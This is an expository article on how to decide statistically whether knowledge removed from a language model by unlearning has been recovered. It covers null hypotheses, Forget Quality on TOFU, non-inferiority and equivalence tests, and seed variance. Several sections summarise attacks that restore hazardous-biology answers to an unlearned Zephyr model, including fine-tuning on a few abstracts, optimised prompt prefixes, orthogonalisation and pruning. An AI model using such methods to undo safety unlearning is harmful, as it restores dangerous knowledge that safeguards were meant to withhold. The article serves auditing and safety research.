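# Statistical definitions of successful knowledge recovery from an unlearned model

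## What an audit of an unlearned model has to decide

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Developers apply it to private records, copyrighted text and hazardous knowledge, such as facts that would help someone build a biological weapon. To audit an unlearned model, an auditor attacks it by prompting, retraining or editing it, and measures whether the knowledge comes back. The measurement is usually a test score, which can rise for several reasons, so whether a given rise counts as recovery is a statistical question.

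Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) show the difficulty in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They tested Zephyr-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters, on WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 four-option questions about dangerous biology. The original model answered 64.4% correctly. Unlearning with a method called RMU lowered the score to 29.9%, but fine-tuning the unlearned model (training it a little further) on five text samples raised it to 62.4%.

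The five samples were abstracts of scientific papers on the topics that RMU had targeted, not test questions. The caption of the results table places them in the targeted material, although later accounts sometimes describe them as harmless biology. Ten samples of harmless biology did nearly as well, bringing the score to 61.6%.

An auditor can set the 62.4% beside four other scores.

| Compared with | Score | What the comparison can settle |
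|---|---|---|
| Random guessing among four options | 25% | Whether the model does better than blind choice |
| The unlearned model before the attack | 29.9% | Whether the attack changed anything |
| The original model | 64.4% | How much of the lost accuracy came back |
| A never-trained model after the same attack | missing | Whether the attack brought out old knowledge or supplied something new |

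Only a comparison with a never-trained model, one built like the original but without the material to be forgotten, gives direct evidence of where the 62.4% came from. A model can beat random guessing without knowing any biology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. A rise from 29.9% might therefore reflect new skill at answering multiple-choice questions rather than recovered knowledge. Even a score equal to the original model's is ambiguous, because an attack that taught the model the answers would produce it too.

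The results table of Łucki and colleagues has columns for the original model, two unlearning methods and a form of safety training, but none for a model never trained on the dangerous material. This is mostly because repeating the original training on filtered text would be expensive. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models of their own from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats. Further training on Wikipedia text did not raise these models' scores on the dangerous questions, whereas the same training quickly undid a method that only blocks such knowledge. These models differ from Zephyr, so their scores cannot substitute for the missing column. But the results make it less likely that training on a little unrelated text would raise the score of a model that never learned the material to 60%.

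However, in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on quiz questions about invented authors, and its accuracy rose on questions about other invented authors it had never encountered. An auditor therefore has to measure the never-trained score after the attack rather than assume it is unchanged.

### The data, the models and the attacks

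Unlearning starts from a forget set, which is text containing what the model should lose, and a retain set, which is training data whose effect should stay. For WMDP-Bio, the forget set covers subjects such as enhanced pandemic pathogens, and the retain set covers general biology. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both the WMDP questions and the unlearning method RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). They remain a standard test bed. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) compares a new method with RMU on Zephyr-7B and measures forgetting by plain accuracy on the WMDP questions.

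RMU works on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer computes as it reads a text. Training minimises

loss = average over forget-set tokens of ‖M(t) − c·u‖² + α × average over retain-set tokens of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖²

where M(t) is the activation of the model in training at token t (a word or piece of a word), M₀(t) is the original model's activation there, u is a fixed random direction, c sets its size and α weighs the two parts. The first part pushes activations towards noise whenever the text concerns a forbidden subject. The second keeps everything else as it was. Nothing in the formula requires the stored facts to disappear, as long as the noise keeps the later layers from using them.

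Attacks differ in what they change. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Prompt attacks change only the input, searching for wording that draws out the answers. Łucki and colleagues optimised a prefix of about a hundred tokens, placed it before every question, and got 53.9% from the RMU model. Orthogonalisation subtracts a chosen direction from the activations while the model runs, and it gave 64.7%. Pruning deletes selected weights, here 0.9% of them, and gave 54.0%. The logit lens only translates each layer's activations into words, without changing the model, to see whether an answer is already present. Its best layer gave 31.8%.

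### Suppressed knowledge and removed knowledge

Knowledge that an attack can bring back without teaching it was still in the weights. Unlearning had suppressed it, that is, made it hard to reach. Removal is a stronger claim, and Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give it an exact definition. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights after the original training and U the unlearning process. Then U has fully removed the answer if and only if

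I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. Imagine that the true year had been 1949 and that the developers had trained and then unlearned the model in the same way. If removal is complete, nobody could tell from the final weights which of the two worlds the model came from.

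An auditor cannot check this directly, so Deeb and Roger use an indirect test. They choose facts that reveal almost nothing about one another and unlearn all of them. They then attack the model by fine-tuning it on some of the facts, and score it on the rest, which the attacker never sees. For facts learned in the original training, the attack recovered at least 88% of the model's pre-unlearning accuracy with current unlearning methods. Because the fine-tuning facts reveal almost nothing about the facts used for scoring, most of the recovered accuracy must have come from the weights.

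Orthogonalisation supports the same conclusion for RMU, because it changes no weights. Łucki and colleagues used the original model to find the direction that they subtracted, which may have introduced some of that model's knowledge. Versions that used only the unlearned model scored 52.5% and 54.6%, well below the 64.7% reached using the original model but still more than 20 points above the score before the attack.

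A low score before an attack is weak evidence of removal. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Cooper Stickland (2024) scored the same public RMU model differently and got 14.6%, far below guessing. The model often gave no answer, but when it did, it was right 39.1% of the time. After fine-tuning on ordinary web text, it scored 65.7%, against 66.3% for the original model. Łucki and colleagues instead took whichever of the four letters the model rated most probable, so every question got an answer. This explains at least part of the gap between 14.6% and their 29.9%.

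Whether suppression is enough depends on who will have access to the model's weights. RMU's designers assumed an adversary who can only send prompts, and suppression that withstands prompting may be enough for a company that keeps its weights private. Once the weights are public, anyone can fine-tune them. Łucki and colleagues apply a strict rule suited to that case, under which unlearning has failed if at least one attack recovers "significant accuracy" either without changing the weights or by training on data that has little to do with the target knowledge. The rule does not specify how large a rise in accuracy is significant, or how to interpret one success among many attempts.

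### The vocabulary of a statistical test

An invented example introduces the terms. A student takes a quiz of 20 questions with four options each and gets 9 right. Someone guessing blindly would get 5 right on average. Did the student know anything?

The **null hypothesis** is the assumption that the test tries to reject, here that every answer was a guess with a one-in-four chance of being right. The **alternative hypothesis** is that the student's chance was higher. The **p-value** is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed:

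p = Σ C(20, k) × 0.25ᵏ × 0.75²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 9 to 20, ≈ 0.041

Here C(20, k) counts the ways of getting exactly k of the 20 questions right. About 4 blind guessers in 100 would do this well. This does not mean there is a 4% chance that this student was guessing. By a common convention, a p-value below 0.05 is grounds to reject the null hypothesis.

A **false positive** occurs when the tester rejects a true null hypothesis. If the pass mark is 9 correct answers, a blind guesser passes 4.1% of the time. A **false negative** occurs when a student with real knowledge fails. **Power** is the probability of avoiding a false negative, and it depends on how much the student knows. The quiz has a power of 75% for a student with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, but only 24% for a student with a 35% chance. A quiz of 100 questions with a suitable pass mark would raise the power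 for the second student to roughly 70%.

The calculation above is a **one-sided test**, because it counts only high scores as evidence. A **two-sided test** also counts surprisingly low scores. Its p-value is usually estimated by doubling the one-sided p-value, which gives 0.082 here, so the student no longer passes. Because the choice of test can change the result, the tester must make it before seeing the score. A one-sided test is the natural choice for recovery, since the concern is a rise in the score. But it would not detect a score such as 14.6% on four-choice questions, which is far below what guessing usually produces.

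A **confidence interval** gives a range of true success rates that fit the data. If nine out of 20 attempts succeed, the observed rate is 45% and the 95% interval runs from 23% to 68%. Over many repetitions, intervals calculated this way will contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

Applying the same arithmetic to the published Zephyr scores gives a 95% interval of about 27.4% to 32.4% for the unlearned model before any attack, which excludes 25% (own calculation, treating the 1,273 questions as independent). The one-sided p-value against blind guessing is about 0.00003, so an auditor who took 25% as the null hypothesis would have concluded, before any attack, that the model had biological knowledge. The calculation is sound, but that conclusion is doubtful because a rule about answer length also does well on these questions.

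After fine-tuning, the model scores 62.4%, with an interval of about 59.7% to 65.1%. That interval includes the original model's 64.4%, so the result is consistent with complete recovery or with a shortfall of a few points. The interval accounts only for chance in which questions are on the test, and a second fine-tuning run might have given a different score. Łucki and colleagues also label the 62.4% as their best result, which will tend to be higher than a typical one.

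### What each error costs

If the null hypothesis is that the knowledge is gone, a false positive means concluding that a model still has knowledge that was in fact removed. The developer may then discard a method that worked, or unlearn more forcefully and damage abilities that the model should keep. That damage can be considerable. In tests by Łucki and colleagues, the unlearning method NPO resisted attacks better than RMU, but it cut the model's score on a general knowledge test from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU cut it only to 57.1%. False positives can also mislead researchers about the whole field. Feng and colleagues argue that existing audits may have made unlearning look worse than it is by teaching models during the attack.

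A false negative leaves hazardous knowledge in a model that has passed its audit. If the developer then publishes the weights, nobody can recall the copies. An auditor who uses only weak attacks can easily make this error. With the logit lens alone, an auditor of the RMU model would have seen a score of 31.8%, less than two points above the starting score, and might have approved the model even though its score could be returned to 62.4% with five abstracts.

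Too few questions have the same effect. Deeb and Roger score recovery on groups of 157 held-out facts. If a model's remaining knowledge lifts its true accuracy from 25% to 30%, a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect this only about 40% of the time with 157 four-choice questions, and about 99% of the time with 1,273 (own calculation). In both cases, the 5% level limits only the risk of rejecting a successful removal. An auditor who starts from the assumption that the knowledge is gone therefore has no set limit on the risk of missing knowledge that remains.

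## The null hypothesis and who bears the burden of proof

The choice of null hypothesis determines which mistake an audit keeps rare and who has to supply the evidence. If the null is that the knowledge is gone, the auditor must show that some remains, and a small audit favours the developer. Under the opposite null, the developer must show that the knowledge is gone, and a small audit will rarely be enough. Researchers have mostly used the null that the knowledge is gone, although they have stated it in at least four ways.

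### Four ways to state that the knowledge is gone

The simplest is that the model's accuracy equals chance. With four options per question and a true accuracy of p, this chance null is

H₀: p = 0.25

*TULIP* (2026), which introduces an unlearning method, applies this standard to the WMDP questions and treats accuracy closer to 25% as a sign of more effective unlearning. Testing against the chance null requires no second model. However, the test considers only the model's answers, so a model that has merely suppressed its knowledge can satisfy the null, while a never-trained model can violate it by favouring long answers.

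The never-trained null replaces the fixed 25% with a comparison model:

H₀: F_U = F_N

Here F_U is the distribution of some output of the unlearned model over the forget set, such as the probability it gives to each correct answer. F_N is the same distribution for a model never trained on the forget set. A habit of picking long answers no longer counts as knowledge, because the never-trained model should share it. The auditor has to obtain such a model first, and the conclusion applies only to the output chosen for the comparison.

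The information null is the definition of removal from Deeb and Roger, I(U(θ), Y) = 0, under which the final weights reveal nothing about the answer Y. Accuracy puts a floor under the information. In their example of the World Health Organization, if 1948 and 1949 are equally likely beforehand, and someone with the weights can name the right year with probability a, a standard result gives

I(U(θ), Y) ≥ 1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

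in bits. An accuracy of 75% implies at least 0.19 bits out of a possible 1 (own calculation). An accuracy of 50% implies nothing, because a better attack might still find the answer. An accuracy of 0% implies the full bit, since anyone who knew that the model always chose the wrong year could reverse its answers. Deeb and Roger accordingly take high accuracy after an attack as proof of information in the weights, but accuracy near chance only as a sign that there is probably little. They also restrict the definition to facts that are practically impossible to guess.

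The (ε, δ) null compares whole distributions of weights. Training is partly random, so each repetition gives slightly different weights. Let A(D) be the weights from training on all the data D, and A(D ∖ S) the weights from training without the forget set S. An unlearning method U meets the condition if, for every set R of possible weights,

Pr[A(D ∖ S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U(A(D)) ∈ R] + δ

and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. When ε and δ are both zero, the distributions are identical.

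Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, restate this condition as a limit on tests. An auditor receives a model and must decide between the null "trained without S" and the alternative "trained on everything, then unlearned". If P_FA is the probability of a false alarm and P_MD the probability of a missed detection, every test obeys

P_FA + e^ε × P_MD ≥ 1 − δ
e^ε × P_FA + P_MD ≥ 1 − δ

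With a false-alarm rate of 5% and a negligible δ, the power of any test is at most 5% when ε is 0, 14% when it is 1, 37% when it is 2 and 95% when it is 3 (own calculation). This limit applies to every test on the weights, including attacks not yet invented, but it is useful only when ε is small.

The condition is hard to establish for a language model. The guarantee that Lin and colleagues build on assumes that the training loss is strongly convex, or shaped like a single bowl, and a language model's loss is not. Checking the condition by experiment requires many retrained and many unlearned models, because the condition describes a method over repeated runs rather than one set of weights. The organisers of a 2023 unlearning competition asked for more than 500 model copies.

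The four nulls can disagree about the same model, as these invented cases show.

| Case | Chance null | Never-trained null | Information null | (ε, δ) null, small values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts suppressed, every answer a guess | True | Depends on the output compared | False | False |
| All weights replaced by random numbers | True | Depends on the output compared | True | False |
| Never-trained model, answers impossible to infer | True | True | True | True |
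| Never-trained model that infers answers from its other data | False | True | False | True |

### Removing records and removing a concept

Whether a model may keep answers that it can infer depends on what the developer set out to remove. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, argue that researchers use one word for two tasks. "Untraining" removes the influence of particular records, as when a person asks a company to delete their data. They reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, of which the forget set is only a sample. If S_full stands for every training example of the concept, the tasks call for different never-trained models:

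to remove records: A(D ∖ S)
to remove a concept: A(D ∖ S_full)

In one illustration, a model learns to recognise shapes, and the forget set holds two circles and a star. A model retrained without those three examples still recognises the circles, because many other circles remain in the data, but it gets the star wrong. A model retrained without any circles or stars recognises neither shape.

How much deleting a record should change a model depends on the record's memorisation score. This is the probability that a model predicts the record's label after training with the record, minus the probability after training without it. A photograph of a cat labelled "chair" has a high score because no other data would lead a model to that answer. For records with scores near zero, leaving the model unchanged would be a correct way to remove the records, but it would not remove the underlying concept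 at all.

The verdict can depend on which model serves as the baseline. Suppose the forget set holds 100 papers about a virus and the training data contains 400 more. After the same attack, the unlearned model scores 57%, a model trained without the 100 papers scores 58%, and a model trained without any of the 500 scores 33%. An auditor checking the removal of the records would compare 57% with 58% and find no recovery, but one checking the removal of the subject would compare 57% with 33% and find a great deal.

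The ambiguity also arises in published results. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that most unlearning runs on a benchmark of invented authors barely changed the models' internal structure. These runs could have correctly removed records or failed to remove a concept, so the paper recommends judging them by the models' behaviour.

Retraining without a concept's examples does not always remove the concept either. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, retrained image classifiers without one class of pictures. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 narrow classes, the missing class was still easy to recover from the retrained model's internal representations, presumably because the model had learned most of the relevant features from related classes.

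An audit of whether a model has unlearned a concept, such as hazardous biology, needs a comparison model that has seen none of the relevant text. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data come close to meeting this requirement. But nobody can list every document that conveys a concept, so the comparison depends on which documents the filter removes. Triantafillou and colleagues add that the forget sets used with large language models may not have been in the training data. Deeb and Roger avoid much of the difficulty by choosing facts that other text does not reveal, so removing the record of such a fact also removes the answer.

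### Forget Quality: a test against a never-trained model

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test of the never-trained null. They had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, then fine-tuned language models on the result. An unlearning method has to remove 2, 10 or 20 authors (40, 200 or 400 questions). Because the authors do not exist, producing a never-trained model takes little compute, since it only requires fine-tuning on the remaining authors.

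The test uses a quantity called the truth ratio:

R = [average of P(wrong answer | question)^(1/length)] ÷ P(correct answer | question)^(1/length)

The correct answer is rephrased so that a model gets no credit for exact wording, and the average is over five wrong answers in the same style. The exponent corrects for answer length in tokens. One question is which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro writes in. The correct answer is historical fiction, and a wrong one is romance. If a model gives the correct answer a length-corrected probability of 0.60 and the wrong ones an average of 0.15 (invented numbers), its truth ratio is 0.25. If it gives all the answers the same length-corrected probability, the ratio is 1.

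Maini and colleagues calculate the ratio for every forget-set question, once with the unlearned model and once with the never-trained model. They compare the two sets of ratios with a two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Its statistic D is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 60% of one model's ratios lie below 0.8 and only 40% of the other's do, D is at least 0.20. With n questions per model, the test rejects equality at level α when

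D > √(−ln(α/2) ÷ 2) × √(2/n)

The p-value of this test is the model's Forget Quality. Maini and colleagues take a high value as a sign of strong forgetting, with 0.05 as the threshold.

The difficulty is that the p-value depends on the number of questions as well as the gap. The table shows the results of their formula for the three forget sets (own calculation).

| Questions | Smallest gap that fails at 5% | Forget Quality when the gap is 0.20 |
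|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.0007 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.0000002 |

A gap of 0.20 passes easily with 2 authors and fails badly with 20. In one comparison by Maini and colleagues, the original model, with nothing removed, had a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ on 400 questions, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.33. The same gap on 40 questions would give a p-value of 0.03, so an unlearning method that closed only a tenth of it would pass. In practice, none of the four baseline methods reached 0.05 on the smallest forget set, so the gaps there must have been wider.

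The effect also appears in a later paper, *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026), which tests a method that steers a model's activations while it runs. With a one-billion-parameter model, the method scored 0.77 on 40 questions, a clear pass, and 0.0014 on 200, a clear failure. Working backwards through the formula gives gaps of about 0.15 and 0.19 (own calculation). If the two gaps were swapped, the scores would be about 0.47 on 40 questions and 0.02 on 200. The verdicts would be the same, so the number of questions decided them.

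The underlying error is to treat a failure to reject the null as evidence for it. A p-value can be high because the models are alike or because the test has too few questions to tell them apart, so a high value cannot support the null. Yet Maini and colleagues describe Forget Quality as a measure of confidence that the two distributions are the same, and *Replay What Matters* (2026) still says that a higher p-value "supports the null hypothesis".

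### P-values as scores

Forget Quality still ranks methods correctly when each is run once on the same forget set, as in many comparisons. For a fixed number of questions, a smaller gap always gives a higher p-value. Reporting the gap itself would give the same ranking and would also allow comparison between forget sets of different sizes.

The ranking argument does not extend to averages. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (Block, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) reports the mean Forget Quality of each method over five trials. Suppose one trial gives 0.90 and the other four each give 0.001. The mean is 0.18, above the 0.05 threshold, although the test rejects equality in four of the five trials.

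The results also show how much whether a method passes depends on the forget set. A preference-training method had a p-value of 0.535 when it had to remove 10 authors and 0.020 when it had to remove 20. RMU's fell from 0.532 to 0.001. The doubled number of questions could explain these drops, but removing more authors may also be harder, and the two effects cannot be separated using the p-values alone.

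Another problem with RMU's 0.532 is that the model that produced it had a utility score of zero on everything it was supposed to keep. Maini and colleagues had warned that a model that produces gibberish may rate right and wrong answers alike, much as a never-trained model does. They therefore pair Forget Quality with a separate measure of usefulness.

The result also depends on which output the auditor compares. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) finds that Forget Quality changes considerably when the calculation uses the rephrased answers instead of the original ones.

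Statistical dependence also affects the p-values. The formula assumes two independent samples, but both models answer the same questions, and 20 of them concern each author. When Maini and colleagues compared never-trained models with one another on forget-set questions, the p-values ranged from 0.77 to 0.99. Independent samples from identical distributions would produce low values as often as high ones. Three comparisons are too few to be sure, but they suggest that the test rejects the null hypothesis too rarely when both models answer the same questions.

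A small audit can hardly refute exact equality, but a large one can be sensitive enough to refute it even for a model that never saw the forget set. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) compares unlearned models with a retrained one and rejects equality for every approximate unlearning method. Even with some tolerance, its test also detects a difference when the supposedly unlearned model was in fact retrained without the forget set, but with another batch size or half as many training steps.

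The same paper proposes a null hypothesis under which unlearning succeeds if the unlearned model is closer to the retrained model than to the original. This allows for harmless variation, but a model just past the halfway point would satisfy it while keeping nearly half of the original model's difference from the retrained one.

### Reversing the burden

The alternative is to state how much remaining knowledge would be negligible and to require evidence that the true amount is smaller. If p₀ is the accuracy of a model without the knowledge and Δ is the margin, the hypotheses become

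H₀: p ≥ p₀ + Δ (knowledge at or above the margin remains)
H₁: p < p₀ + Δ (any remaining knowledge is below the margin)

Medical researchers use this design, called a non-inferiority test, to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. The 5% level now limits the risk of approving a model whose true accuracy is at or above p₀ + Δ. The auditor can run the test by calculating a one-sided 95% upper confidence bound for the accuracy and checking that it is below p₀ + Δ.

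Suppose chance is 25%, the margin is 5 points and the model scores 25% after an attack. With 157 questions, the upper bound is

0.25 + 1.645 × √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 157) ≈ 0.307

or 30.7%. This exceeds 30%, so the audit has not excluded knowledge above the margin, even though the model scored exactly at chance. With 1,273 questions the bound is 27.0%, and the model passes (own calculation). Under the chance null, both audits would have ended with the same failure to reject.

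The design also gives a developer with a sound method a reason to pay for a larger audit. If the model's true accuracy is 25%, it will pass about 40% of the time with 157 questions and about 99% of the time with 1,273 (own calculation). Under the chance null, extra questions can only hurt the developer's chance of passing.

An auditor who wants to show that the unlearned model matches a never-trained one has to rule out differences in both directions. A score far below the never-trained model's can be a trace of the unlearning itself, as when a model avoids every correct answer. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports an example in models that predict material properties. Gradient ascent, which unlearns by increasing the model's error on the forget set, overshot and ended up furthest from the retrained model among the settings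 compared.

The usual procedure for showing equivalence is two one-sided tests (TOST). *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), a paper on another subject, describes it for an average difference μ. The two null hypotheses are μ ≤ −Δ and μ ≥ +Δ. The researcher declares equivalence only if both tests reject at the 5% level, which happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for μ lies between −Δ and +Δ.

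A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the equivalence margin. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) compares two training settings for a family of language models on the SST-2 task. The accuracies differed by 0.84 points, with an interval from 0.67 to 1.01. The difference was significant because the interval excludes zero, but the settings were equivalent within a margin of 2 points. At a margin of 1 point, the interval extended 0.01 points past the margin, and the paper leaves equivalence "neither established nor excluded".

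Researchers can also misread this third outcome by taking a failure to show equivalence as proof of a difference. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether unlearned models still match the original ones on text that they should have kept, with a margin of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. None of the p-values fell below 0.05, and the paper concludes that equivalence "is therefore rejected". A real difference is plausible for one measure, which dropped from 0.98 to 0.79. For another, the scores were 1.0 and 0.979, well inside the margin, so it is more likely that the sample was too small.

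It also matters what the unlearned model is equivalent to. Habbati and colleagues found that three versions of one unlearning method, which differed only in the weights they were allowed to change, gave equivalent results on the ten-class image set CIFAR-10. But all three were equally poor at removing the target class, leaving it about 52 points more recoverable than in a never-trained model.

### Who should set the margin

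A 5-point margin on WMDP-Bio allows a true accuracy of just under 30%. A model that guesses whenever it does not know the answer could therefore know up to about 85 of the 1,273 answers and still pass (own calculation). Whether 85 facts about dangerous biology are negligible depends on which facts they are and how someone could use them. An average score gives every question the same weight, so a model could pass while still knowing some of the answers that matter most. For personal data, even one remaining address may be too much.

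A margin can be based on the variation between training runs. If models never trained on the forgotten data differ by 3 points across random seeds, even a perfect unlearning method could not reliably meet a margin of 1. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* took this approach, setting its margin at twice a tolerance measured in its own data. Used alone, however, this approach would let an audit accept more leftover knowledge when training is more erratic.

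The possible harm limits how large the margin can be. Habbati and colleagues justified their 5-point margin by both the variation between seeds and the size of difference that would matter to an attacker. When results vary between runs by more than the harm the auditor can accept, it is sensible to average over more runs rather than widen the margin.

Developers have an interest in a wide margin. In Lin and colleagues' model of data deletion, stricter unlearning makes a company's AI model perform worse, so the company prefers to do less of it unless it faces inspections and fines. A company that fails an inspection must meet a minimum standard of deletion that it did not choose. The same reasoning suggests that a regulator, or others who would bear the harm, should set an audit's margin before anyone has seen the scores. The auditor can supply the facts about noise and feasibility. Publishing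 the upper bound, such as 27.0% or 30.7%, would let readers with a stricter view apply their own margin.

Reversing the burden of proof makes it hard for a model to pass when the forget set is small. If an audit has only 20 questions about one person and the model answers 5 correctly, the 95% upper bound on its accuracy is about 46% (own calculation), so the model would fail under any reasonable margin. Rephrasing the questions adds little information because the new versions test the same facts. The developer must also meet the margin under every attack in the audit, which makes passing even harder.

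The conventional null therefore still has a place in research. Someone who claims that a new attack recovers knowledge should have to prove it, especially given Feng and colleagues' concern that some attacks teach the model the answers. A developer who wants to publish a model's weights claims instead that the knowledge is gone, and has more reason to bear the burden of proof because the release cannot be undone.

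## Scoring answers and setting a threshold above chance

Whoever bears the burden of proof, an audit needs a way to mark the model's answers and a figure for the score of a model without the knowledge. On a multiple-choice test, suppose that such a model gets each question right with probability c, independently of the others. The probability that it gets at least k of n questions right is

p = Σ C(n, j) × cʲ × (1 − c)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = k to n

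This is the exact binomial test, which the quiz example applied to 20 questions. The threshold is the smallest k for which p is at most 5%. The table lists this threshold for four-choice questions, where c = 0.25 (own calculation).

| Questions | Threshold | Power if the true accuracy is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 157 | 49 correct (31.2%) | 40% |
| 400 | 115 correct (28.8%) | 73% |
| 868 | 239 correct (27.5%) | 95% |
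| 1,273 | 345 correct (27.1%) | 99% |

An auditor can also work backwards from the power. To detect a true accuracy of p₁, the test needs about

n = [(z_α × √(c(1 − c)) + z_β × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − c)]²

questions, where z_α is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test and z_β is 0.84 for 80% power. Detecting 30% against 25% takes about 480 questions. Detecting 35% takes about 120, and detecting 27.5% takes about 1,900, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number (own calculation).

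These figures apply when c is known. If c is a second model's score, it has its own chance error, and detecting the same 5-point difference takes about 985 questions per model. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question, since models tend to get the same questions wrong. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, about 490 questions would be enough (own calculation).

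The threshold applies to one score from a test chosen in advance. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on some randomly generated birthdays and scored it on others it had never seen. Their best accuracy was 31.2%, which equals the threshold for 157 questions, even though the model had nothing to recover. The best result from several training settings will often be that high by luck.

### Dependent questions

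The binomial test also assumes that the questions are independent. In TOFU, 20 questions concern each invented author. A model that guesses an author's nationality from her name may get several of them right together, or several wrong. With m questions per author and a correlation of ρ between their scores, n questions carry as much information as

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.1, then 400 questions are worth 400 ÷ 2.9, or about 138. The threshold for 400 four-choice questions rises from 28.8% to about 31%. An auditor who kept the lower threshold would get a false positive about 16% of the time instead of 5% (own calculation).

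The correlation has to come from data. Miller gives a formula for the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a score:

SE = √(SE₀² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

Here SE₀ is the standard error for independent questions, sᵢ is the score on question i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the corrected error was 1.34 points instead of 0.44, as if the test had about a ninth as many questions. On another reading test, the correction increased the error by only 10%. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, applies this correction and calculates sample sizes.

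WMDP has some of the same dependence. Deeb and Roger found that several of its questions draw on the same piece of information, and they made a filtered version to reduce the overlap. No formula helps much when there are very few groups. TOFU's smallest forget set, for example, covers two authors, too few to estimate how much authors differ.

### Variation between training runs

Adding questions reduces only the error that comes from the choice of questions. The score would also change if someone repeated the training, the unlearning or the attack with another random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a run). Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, separate two of these sources. If I models are trained with different seeds and each is unlearned J times, the variance of the average score is

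(σ²_train + σ²_unlearn ÷ J) ÷ I

Raising J shrinks only the second part, but researchers often unlearn a single trained model several times and report the spread of the results as the method's uncertainty.

Lanyon and colleagues trained 75 image classifiers for each setting and unlearned each one ten times. For the UNSIR method, accuracy on the forgotten class had an average variance of 38.6 between training seeds and 22.9 between unlearning seeds, in squared percentage points. Averaging ten unlearning runs from one trained model would therefore give a standard error of about 6.4 points, compared with 2.5 for one run from each of ten models (own calculation). Another method involved no randomness, so repeating it on the same model always gave the same score, but its variance between training seeds was 455, a standard deviation of about 21 points.

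The spread can also grow during unlearning. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) repeated its experiments on a small language model with four seeds. The confidence intervals for the probability of the target text were narrow for the first few steps and then widened steadily.

The relevant sources of variation depend on the claim. An audit of one model before its release needs to account for randomness in the attack, but not for differences among other models the developer might have trained. Supporting a claim that an unlearning method works requires several trained models. This is practical when the knowledge comes from fine-tuning. For example, Lanyon and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on TOFU in about ten minutes. It is much harder for hazardous biology, which models learn during their original training.

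Suppose an attack's results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points (an invented figure). With 1,273 questions and a score near 25%, the questions contribute a standard error of 1.2 points, so one run has a total standard error of about 3.2 points. Doubling the number of questions would reduce this only to 3.1, while averaging five runs would reduce it to 1.8. The binomial threshold of 27.1% accounts only for the 1.2 points from the questions and ignores the variation between runs.

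### When chance is not one in four

A larger test makes the threshold more precise, but it cannot correct a wrong value of c. One source of error is the answer letters. An unlearned model may answer B to almost everything. If B is correct for 31% of the questions and each other letter for 23% (invented numbers), this model scores 31%, well above the threshold for 1,273 questions. For any model whose answers are unrelated to the content, the expected score is

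c = Σ q_L × k_L, summed over the letters L

where q_L is the share of questions that the model answers with L and k_L is the share for which L is correct.

An auditor can correct for a model's preference for certain letters by asking each question four times, with the correct option in each position once. A model that always picks the same letter then scores exactly 25%. The auditor must average the four results into one score per question because they test the same fact. Another method requires fewer model queries: the auditor keeps the model's letter choices and shuffles the answer key across the questions many times. The resulting scores show how well the model would do from its letter preferences alone.

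Shuffling does not help when the wording of the options reveals the correct one. O'Brien and colleagues showed three large language models the options from WMDP-Bio without the questions. The models still chose correctly 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1% of the time. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 31.8%. If each had guessed independently at random, all three would have been right on about 20 (own calculation). In one of the 405, which asks what an enzyme does in the influenza virus, the correct option is by far the longest and most detailed.

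The problem also occurs outside WMDP. In *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), in 11 of 12 cases, models that saw only the options scored higher than they would have by always choosing the most common letter. Larger models tended to do better, so the chance level rises with the audited model's ability. The paper recommends reporting the options-only score as a stronger baseline.

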